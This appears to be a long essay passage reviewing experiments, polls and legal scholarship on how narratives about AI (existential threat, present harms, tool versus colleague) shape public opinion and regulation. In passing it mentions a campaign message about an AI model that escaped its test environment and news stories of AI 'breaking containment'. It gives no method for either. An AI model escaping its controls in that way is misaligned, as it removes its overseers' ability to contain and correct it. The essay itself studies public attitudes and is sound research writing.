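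In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether these narratives reduce public concern about AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

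Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

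The next table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
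| AI can cause present harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, though only one of those increases was clearly distinguishable from chance, so the headlines don't seem to have distracted people from present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two as about equally serious if they occurred.

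The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few false positives were to be expected, and the result did not appear again in the larger Study 3. A calculation from the published p-values suggests that Study 3 could have missed a small distraction effect, but probably not a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point ratings of present harms.

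Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the result supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the distraction claim and argues that people's worries about AI generally reinforce each other. Study 1 supports that view, since existential headlines raised concern about both kinds of harm, but the later studies support it only weakly. Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

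Rating each risk separately also lets participants call both very serious without choosing between them, whereas newspapers have limited space and voters have limited time to follow the news. The experiments show that warnings of extinction do not make people think present harms are less serious, but they provide less evidence about which risk people would put first if they had to choose.

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in Study 2 about AI policies and measured support for a petition on responsible AI development. The main text of their article gives no results for either, so it does not show whether the headlines changed support for regulation.

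### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI by making people choose between them. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and participants picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

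Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, while existential risk had the lowest average. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

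The ranking comes from people who work in campaigning and policy at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and who wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public. Their aim does not make the ranking wrong. If anything, the ranking runs against what one might expect from them, since they consider extinction a serious possibility.

The bigger problem is that a ranking cannot show whether any message changes minds. Participants only compared messages with each other, and there was no control group that saw no message, so the order could be the same whether all 18 messages made people much more likely to sign a petition or none did. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can also lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, which would have averaged about zero without one low-scoring message about AI as a therapist.

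Even the most compelling of the 18 messages may not lead to political action. In the focus groups that accompanied the research, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Campaigners can combine several AI risks in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message that worked across all the groups began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, went on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with possible catastrophes. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear the parts in different orders, so the order may not explain why the message worked.

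People who hear the full argument for existential risk may also find it more persuasive than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard followed by a conversation that presented two sides. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if they were learning something new.

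There was no control group, however, and people who spend an evening at a talk on AI risk are not typical of the public. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The survey also found that 96 percent of those who answered after the talk agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but agreeing with that general statement is very different from supporting a particular law.

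### Do the effects last?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from answers people gave minutes after reading a message. Brodeur and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi used new participants each time, so they could not follow anyone's opinion from February to June. The Harvard survey took place at the event.

No follow-up shows how long the effects in the regulation experiments described here last, which is a serious gap because a law may take years to pass. If the effect of the environmental warning halved every week, the three people in 100 it persuaded would fall to fewer than one after two weeks. The effect might also last, or grow as people came across similar warnings in the news. The care-robot film left people with a clearer idea of the machine two weeks later, but understanding what a robot does is different from supporting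 a policy.

### Opposing messages and first-hand experience

Outside an experiment, someone who reads a warning about AI will soon see an advertisement for it. Participants in the Georgia State and environmental studies read only one side. In the 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read both the hopeful sentence and the alarming one supported AI about as much as those who read neither. The two messages may have cancelled each other out, although each had little effect on its own.

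Polls can also test opposing arguments by putting an objection into the question. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired each option with the strongest case against it in most of its policy questions. The institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters. Support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent, depending on the question. This range partly reflects differences in policy as well as wording, since the lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models. The results still suggest that support for oversight can withstand a counterargument, at least at the moment people answer.

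People's experience of AI may also compete with messages about it. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) studied this in two German experiments in August 2025, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. They asked about trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not about regulation.

In the first experiment, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version emphasised progress and the other risk. When the article described the chatbot neutrally, trust was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale among readers of the progress version, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. Adding up the published coefficients shows that this difference almost disappeared when the article also called the chatbot precise and objective, or warm and empathetic. No group read an article without either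 emphasis, so the experiment cannot show whether the hopeful version raised trust or the warning lowered it.

In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject, brain–computer interfaces. The article did not reliably change how much they trusted the chatbot (the difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2). The worrying article made people more fearful, and more fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly less, an indirect effect of about 0.05 points.

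People who can try a chatbot for themselves may rely less on what they have read, which could explain the weaker result. But the two experiments also used different articles and topics, so the conversation may not be the reason. Careless answers are another concern. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block, but they relaxed the rule after finding that it would have removed about three-quarters of their participants.

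### Do people act on what they say?

Changes in behaviour would be better evidence than changes in survey answers, because answering a survey takes little effort. The petition in Hoes and Gilardi's work comes closest to a political act, but the main text doesn't report its results, so it provides no evidence here. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to predict what would make them act, and people don't always predict this well. After the environmental warning, participants expected to use chatbots less over the following six months, by 9.3 points on the 200-point scale, but nobody checked whether they did.

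Newer work has not closed this gap. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, combines an index of support for AI regulation with a measure of real behaviour, which is whether participants sign up for training. Signing up is a private response to AI, like the retraining that came up in the jobs focus groups. Researchers could learn more about political action by counting how many people send a prepared letter to their representative, and by checking again a month later.

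### The untested colleague

None of the regulation experiments described here presented AI as a colleague. The benefits in their hopeful texts were better medicine or lower energy use, which a tool could also deliver. Any claim that presenting AI as a colleague raises or lowers public support for regulation is currently a guess.

The nearest test concerns human-like language. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's views on AI before and after they read one of five packets. Four packets described one of two types of AI system in either human-like or plain language. The fifth contained articles about large-scale dangers from AI, to check whether a single session of reading could change opinions at all. This design isolates the wording well, but describing a program as if it had thoughts does not make it a colleague, which also implies shared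 work and shared goals.

The second German experiment tested a warmer presentation by having some participants talk to Kai, a chatbot with a human face and a friendly manner, and others to InfoBot, whose picture was a computer chip. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points on the seven-point scale, but did not trust it more. If the same holds for a digital coworker, people might like it and still want someone to inspect it.

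Calling AI a colleague could plausibly weaken or strengthen support for regulation. It could make AI seem familiar and already subject to ordinary workplace rules, which would weaken the case for new laws. It could also remind people that a colleague that works without rest might take their job, and jobs were the most compelling theme in the message ranking. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same account of what an AI agent does, calling it a "coworker" for half of them and a "tool" for the rest, and then asking who should be liable for its mistakes and whether the government should test it before release.

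## Has public opinion followed the narratives?

In late 2026, many more Americans worry about AI than welcome it. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five recent US surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. He used only surveys of randomly recruited people and left out online panels that anyone can join. In the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Concern was common in both parties, at 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans.

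### What a middle answer does

Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Other pollsters offered different choices, so the balance of opinion looks different. The Gallup row below comes from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University.

| Survey (2026) | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Concerned or excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
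| Gallup, May | More harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life? | 55% | none | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. If Gallup's respondents had been asked Quinnipiac's question and answered as Quinnipiac's did, the 52 percent in the middle would have split into about 25 points positive, 16 negative and 11 with no answer. This estimate is rough, because the two pollsters interviewed different people in different months, one online and one by telephone. Still, it suggests that many people who choose a middle answer lean towards optimism, and that the 9 percent figure understates how many Americans expect some good from AI.

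A survey published by Google found that 33 percent of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks, nearly four times Pew's figure. Google has an interest in favorable results, but its figure is close to Quinnipiac's, so the gap with Pew isn't necessarily due to bias.

### Slower, but not stopped

Polls about the pace of AI give steadier results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports figures of 63 and 2 percent for February. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 percent chose it, apparently instead of "about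 the right pace" or "too slowly", so the choice of options hardly affected the share who thought AI was moving too fast.

Majorities for caution are larger in polls that allow only two answers. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Neither question offers an option for people who are content with the present pace, and neither distinguishes people who want more testing from those who want a ban.

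CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. If the Terminator image dominated public opinion, people would presumably want development stopped. These answers look more like how people view a powerful drug that is still in trials.

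Even so, fear of the worst outcome is common. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, cited by Roser, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes the combined 73 percent as the share who believe the risk exists. That is a fair reading, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely, and the question suggested the danger to respondents. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the most common concerns were misinformation, job losses and data privacy, while concern about threats to human civilisation was less widespread.

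### A servant more than a partner

None of these questions is about the kind of relationship people want with AI. Surveys by the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit that studies how society might treat non-human minds, come closer. It put the same 86 questions to new samples of 1,099 to 1,344 US adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and November 2026. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Americans are significantly more worried than in 2021 about harm to themselves, to the country and to future people. In the latest survey, 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and 69 percent supported a ban on creating sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings and experiences.

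Moral concern for AIs fell over the same years. The share of people who thought sentient AIs should be treated with respect dropped from 75 to 64 percent, and support for welfare standards to protect them dropped from 59 to 51 percent. Both drops are well outside the margin of error. The share who believed that some existing AI is sentient barely changed, from 18 percent in 2021 to 17 percent in 2026, so a loss of belief in AI sentience does not explain the fall in concern.

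Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, thinks people are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs "as if they were already here". Familiarity with AI could be another reason. More people attributed emotions to AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the number had returned to its 2021 level, and people felt less socially connected to AI. One respondent used the tool frame almost word for word, writing that "AI tools are non-living tools".

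This suggests that the public may not accept AI as an equal partner, but it could still accept a subservient colleague like Engelbart's "clerk" of 1962. Most people seem willing to let AI do the work as long as a person keeps the authority. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, people were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control.

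People also don't seem to become more accepting of AI when they think better of its abilities. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. The share fell by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice, but overall attitudes toward AI were no more positive in 2026 than in 2023.

### Worry outside the United States

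Gallup also surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, with funding from Microsoft. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

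That seems to contradict a 25-country Pew survey from 2025. IT-Online reported that a median of 34 percent of adults across those countries were mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited, and that the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. Much of the conflict probably comes from which feelings each survey counts as positive. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) notes that curiosity was by far the most common positive feeling in Gallup's study. People can be curious about something that alarms them, and Pew's scale did not include curiosity.

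Countries differ widely on either measure. In the United States, 74 percent told Gallup they were worried about AI, and only 36 percent thought it would mostly help the country. In Singapore, 77 percent of people who had heard of AI expected it to help. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports Pew's finding that about half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 percent of people in South Korea, the lowest share Pew found.

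Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", but the label doesn't fit neatly. Brazil was among the most concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey, while Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) puts Latin America with Asia among the more enthusiastic regions. Opinion also varies within the West. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate. In the United States, 50 percent said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 46 percent in Britain and 35 percent across seven countries of continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 percent gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

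Films are a poor explanation for that divide, since audiences in Poland and Spain have seen much the same Hollywood stories about AI as audiences in Britain. Tibor Dessewffy points instead to people's experiences. Job losses blamed on AI had not yet begun in Europe, and 63 percent of Americans would consider a data centre next door bad news, at least twice the share in the European countries. News coverage may also differ, and Dessewffy remarks on how much AI dominates the British and American media. The survey does not show how much each of these factors matters.

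### What moved opinion?

The biggest recorded change in American opinion happened quickly. Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Pew survey | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
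| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, when it defined AI first and referred to "computer programs", but the wording did not change between December 2022 and summer 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Decades of science fiction cannot by themselves explain a rise over eight months. They could have shaped how people understood the new chatbots, in which case ChatGPT triggered a fear that films had prepared people to feel.

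The threat frame was also in the news that spring. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction between Pew's two surveys, and ChatGPT had come out only two weeks before the first. Both the warnings and ChatGPT could have contributed to the jump in concern, but neither easily explains why concern then stayed within two points for three years, while the warnings continued and ChatGPT's use kept growing.

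Answers to other questions did change after 2023. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in under a year, to 55 percent in March 2026.

Fear for jobs is the most plausible cause of this recent souring. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73 percent in 2025. In Pew's surveys the share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, even though general concern hardly changed. The shift was sharpest among people who are starting work. Among adults under 30, Gallup recorded these changes in a single year:

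| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% |
| AI will reduce US jobs | 62% | 75% |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% |

The third row suggests another possible explanation, distrust of the companies. Among adults of all ages, trust fell only from 31 to 27 percent. Distrust extends to politicians, as 39 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. But the three answers moved together, so the totals can't show whether job fears caused the distrust, distrust caused the job fears, or young people became more negative about AI in general.

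Job fears are also partly tied to narratives. Few of the people who expect AI to destroy jobs have lost one to it, and many have probably heard the prediction from the news or from executives such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Begeek lists his warnings about employment among the sources of unease. These predictions still frame AI as a threat, though they concern a present harm rather than hostile robots.

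Publicised incidents and warnings from inside the industry are a weaker explanation, at least for the change up to early summer. Gault suggests that Americans are anxious partly because insiders have been telling them in recent months that AI could end all life, alongside a stream of stories about AI "breaking containment". But Gault was writing in late September, and Gallup's international interviews had ended in July. Gallup's American figure had already risen by early May, and Quinnipiac's by March. By the time AP-NORC asked its question in late September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Yet the share of people who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast was within a point of Pew's figure from February. The two polls offered different answer options, so comparing them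 could miss a modest change, but probably not a surge of alarm.

### What using AI does to fear

Experience with AI helped in a British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, as we would expect if unfamiliarity were the problem. In July 2023, they randomly encouraged 504 people with ChatGPT accounts to use it on three work-like tasks and told another 537 not to. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The best performers earned a bonus.

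Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits for people like themselves and to think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Their fear of losing their own jobs did not change on average.

These effects are large for a session of about half an hour, and larger than most effects of the written messages other researchers have tested. The comparison group also had accounts, so the experiment may understate the effect on a complete newcomer. On the other hand, participants answered straight after the program had helped them, and the ChatGPT of 2023 could do far less than current systems. People might be less relaxed after watching an agent do a week of their work than after getting help with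 an email.

Across the United States, AI use and worry about AI have grown together. Rutgers found that 72 percent of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. This is compatible with the British result. If each new user became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a threat, the extra 22 percent of the population would lower the national figure by only about 1.5 to 2.2 points (0.22 × 7 and 0.22 × 10). Modest bad news about jobs could easily raise it by more than that.

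Many people who use AI regularly still worry about it. Begeek reports that 68 percent of daily users in the United States were worried, only six points below the figure for all Americans. Across Gallup's countries, frequent users tended to be less worried and more trusting, but Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". The British experiment shows that use can reduce fear, but people who are already at ease with AI may also use it more.

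### How far a trend can be traced to a frame

A trend in public opinion can weaken a claim about framing when the timing is wrong, as it is for warnings that came after the interviews. Trends are much less useful for confirming such a claim, because several influences can overlap. In early 2023, people encountered ChatGPT, read about the risk of extinction from AI and heard predictions of mass unemployment within the same few months, and a national percentage cannot separate their effects.

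Stable poll results are also hard to interpret. Concern about AI has stayed at 50 to 52 percent in Pew's surveys since 2023. This could mean that later warnings and later advertising for AI coworkers had no effect, or that their effects cancelled out. The warnings may also have kept concern from fading as people got used to chatbots. There is no data on what US opinion would have been without them.

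*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on public attitudes, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in that research. A monthly survey of the same people could record what they had read about AI, whether they used it and whether their employer was cutting staff. It could at least show which of these came before a change of mind. For now, job fears are the best available explanation for the shift since 2025, and we don't know how much framing AI as a threat contributed to the 2023 jump.

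## Do stories about AI reach lawmakers and change regulation?

Lawmakers follow the same news as everyone else, but they also hear from lobbyists, experts and campaigners who choose stories to win their attention. To test whether such stories win attention, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, randomised which emails legislators received.

### Six emails to 7,300 offices

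In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six versions. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two, the controls, only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed technological competition and the other ethics. The stories were about real events, such as the growing rivalry with China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar on AI that December.

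The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Offices that received a story engaged 34 percent more than the control group, and those that received expert information engaged 28 percent more. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Their summary for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives a figure of 30 percent for stories, which doesn't change the conclusion. Framing the issue around ethics also worked as well as framing it around competition, regardless of the lawmaker's party.

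These are relative increases, so the number of additional offices that responded depends on the control group's response rate. Suppose the groups were equal in size, with about 2,430 offices receiving a story. If 5 percent of the control group responded, a 34 percent increase would mean about 41 more responses. If 1 percent did, it would mean about eight more.

Even a large effect on engagement would not show an effect on the law. Clicking a link takes a second, and a staff member may have done it rather than the lawmaker. Webinar attendance doesn't show whether someone afterwards wants a strict law, a subsidy or no law at all. The control email also gave people less to click on, so part of the difference in engagement may reflect curiosity about the link.

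The result counts against the assumption that only technical arguments work on a technical subject. Stories and facts both worked best in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that this makes it harder to inform politicians, since the legislatures with the least access to information were also the hardest to reach. The experiment did not test a story about a hostile machine or a digital coworker.

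### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked politicians what they wanted, which is a closer measure of how they would vote than clicks are. They surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it.

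| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is far too large to be due to chance. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT contributed to it but cannot rule out other influences. For example, the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement while the second survey was under way.

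A story can persuade a politician that AI is dangerous while party loyalty still decides which policies they support. Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of most risks and benefits, yet Democrats were more willing to support regulation. Although 48 percent of officials expected AI to reduce jobs in their own community, 58 percent rejected a universal basic income, the most radical remedy on offer.

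Fifty-seven percent of these officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues count 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, but only 14 became law. Some of these laws addressed present harms by limiting profiling and faked material in political advertising.

### How a comparison becomes a rule

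Stories can also affect the law through the words officials and judges use for a new technology. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He describes how a metaphor can influence what engineers build, which scholars study it, which risks politicians take up, which remedies seem natural to them, and how judges later apply the law.

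The table lists five of Maas's comparisons. "Companion" is the closest to the colleague frame because he uses it to cover the "cobot", a robot that works beside people.

| AI as a … | What policymakers are likely to focus on |
|---|---|
| Product | Safety rules for goods, and how governments buy them |
| Tool | Reliability and engineering |
| Agent | Incentives, and conflicts between those who give orders and those who carry them out |
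| Companion | Privacy, deception and excessive trust |
| Weapon | The laws of war, proliferation and terrorism |

Each comparison also leaves something out. Product-safety rules can miss dangers that arise while a company is developing a system, and they are poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and these comparisons have very different consequences for whether an army may use the weapons.

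Governments can use more than one comparison for AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how AI can look like a tool under product liability, infrastructure under safety regulation, or an intermediary under online platform rules. Chinese policy has treated AI as a strategic industry, as infrastructure and as a channel for content at the same time.

In American courts, liability for a chatbot's false statements could depend on what judges compare the chatbot to. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share some of that protection if judges compare the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for everything the chatbot produces if they decide that it creates its own content.

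Writers on AI often claim that metaphors influence policy preferences, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim. The evidence suggests a modest effect. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups preferred law and order, so the metaphor changed the size of the majority, much as warnings about AI have done in experiments on regulation.

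Lawyers also choose comparisons that suit their side. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the programs "sophisticated collage tools", which implies copying. People who disagree have compared the programs to an inspector who measures every work of art in detail, which implies that they only learn. In such disputes, legal interests may shape the metaphors rather than the reverse.

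The way AI is defined may also influence policy, though less noticeably. Krafft and colleagues, cited by Maas, found that policymakers tend to define AI by comparing it with human abilities, while AI researchers more often define it by what the technology does. Krafft and colleagues suspect that the human comparison directs policy towards future threats. That is plausible, but it may be that people who already worry about future threats prefer such definitions.

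### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

Framing an AI agent as a tool or as a colleague can lead to different answers about who is responsible when it causes harm. For example, a letting company might use an agent to arrange repairs. If the agent mistakenly cancels a boiler inspection and the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, a tenant could face $50,000 in medical bills.

If the agent is a tool, the tenant's lawyer will ask whether the company used it carelessly, perhaps by letting it cancel safety checks without human approval. The lawyer may also ask whether the software was defective, which could make its developer liable. But if the company took reasonable precautions and the software met the legal standard, the tenant might receive nothing.

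Employment law, by contrast, makes employers in many countries pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer hired and supervised that person with care. If a court extended this rule to AI agents, the tenant could recover the $50,000 from the letting company without proving that the company itself was careless.

Taken literally, then, calling an agent a colleague would make the company that uses it more liable, which executives who put agents on the organisation chart probably don't intend. A company might even try to use the idea to avoid liability, by arguing that the agent acted on its own. After the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, Air Canada made a similar argument, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in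 British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

The comparison with an employee is imperfect, however, because courts normally ask whether the employee was negligent, and software has no legal duty to be careful. A judge would have to ask whether a human clerk who cancelled the same inspection would have been negligent. Legislators could avoid the problem by making whoever deploys an agent liable for the harm it causes, and then it would hardly matter what anyone called the agent. Metaphors can influence a case most when no statute answers the question.

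### *WarGames* and the computer-security directive

Most claims that a story changed a law rest on particular cases. Readers can judge these claims by asking whether the story came before the decision, whether there is a record that the decision-makers used it, and whether they would probably have done the same for other reasons.

The strongest case is *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager unwittingly breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior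 military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought.

According to the record, a president asked about the film in front of witnesses at a meeting. The question led to a series of studies and, 15 months later, to a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. The order of events is consistent with the film having influenced policy.

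Officials might eventually have acted without the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, knew that the US National Security Agency was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and that others could do the same to the United States. But Ware's warning had produced no national policy in 16 years. The film seems to have led the president to pay attention sooner, and experts supplied the content of the policy.

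Ware had also helped the film's writers, who visited him to ask whether their plot was plausible. He told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so that they could work from home. The president therefore received, through the film, a warning from an expert who had not reached him directly, which makes the film poor evidence that an invented danger can produce a law.

Reagan asked about the break-in. The film also shows a military computer that almost starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from reality. That plot is closer to the Terminator image, but the directive dealt with hackers and spies. The directive did not last in its original form. It put the National Security Agency in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's, and Congress passed a law to override it.

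New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives the same account. Both draw on Kaplan's work, so their agreement adds little independent support.

### The campaign that avoided the Terminator

Charli Carpenter argues in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that science fiction at first held back the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, although one might expect the campaign to be a clear example of a film plot turning into policy. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events to test that expectation, as *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) explains.

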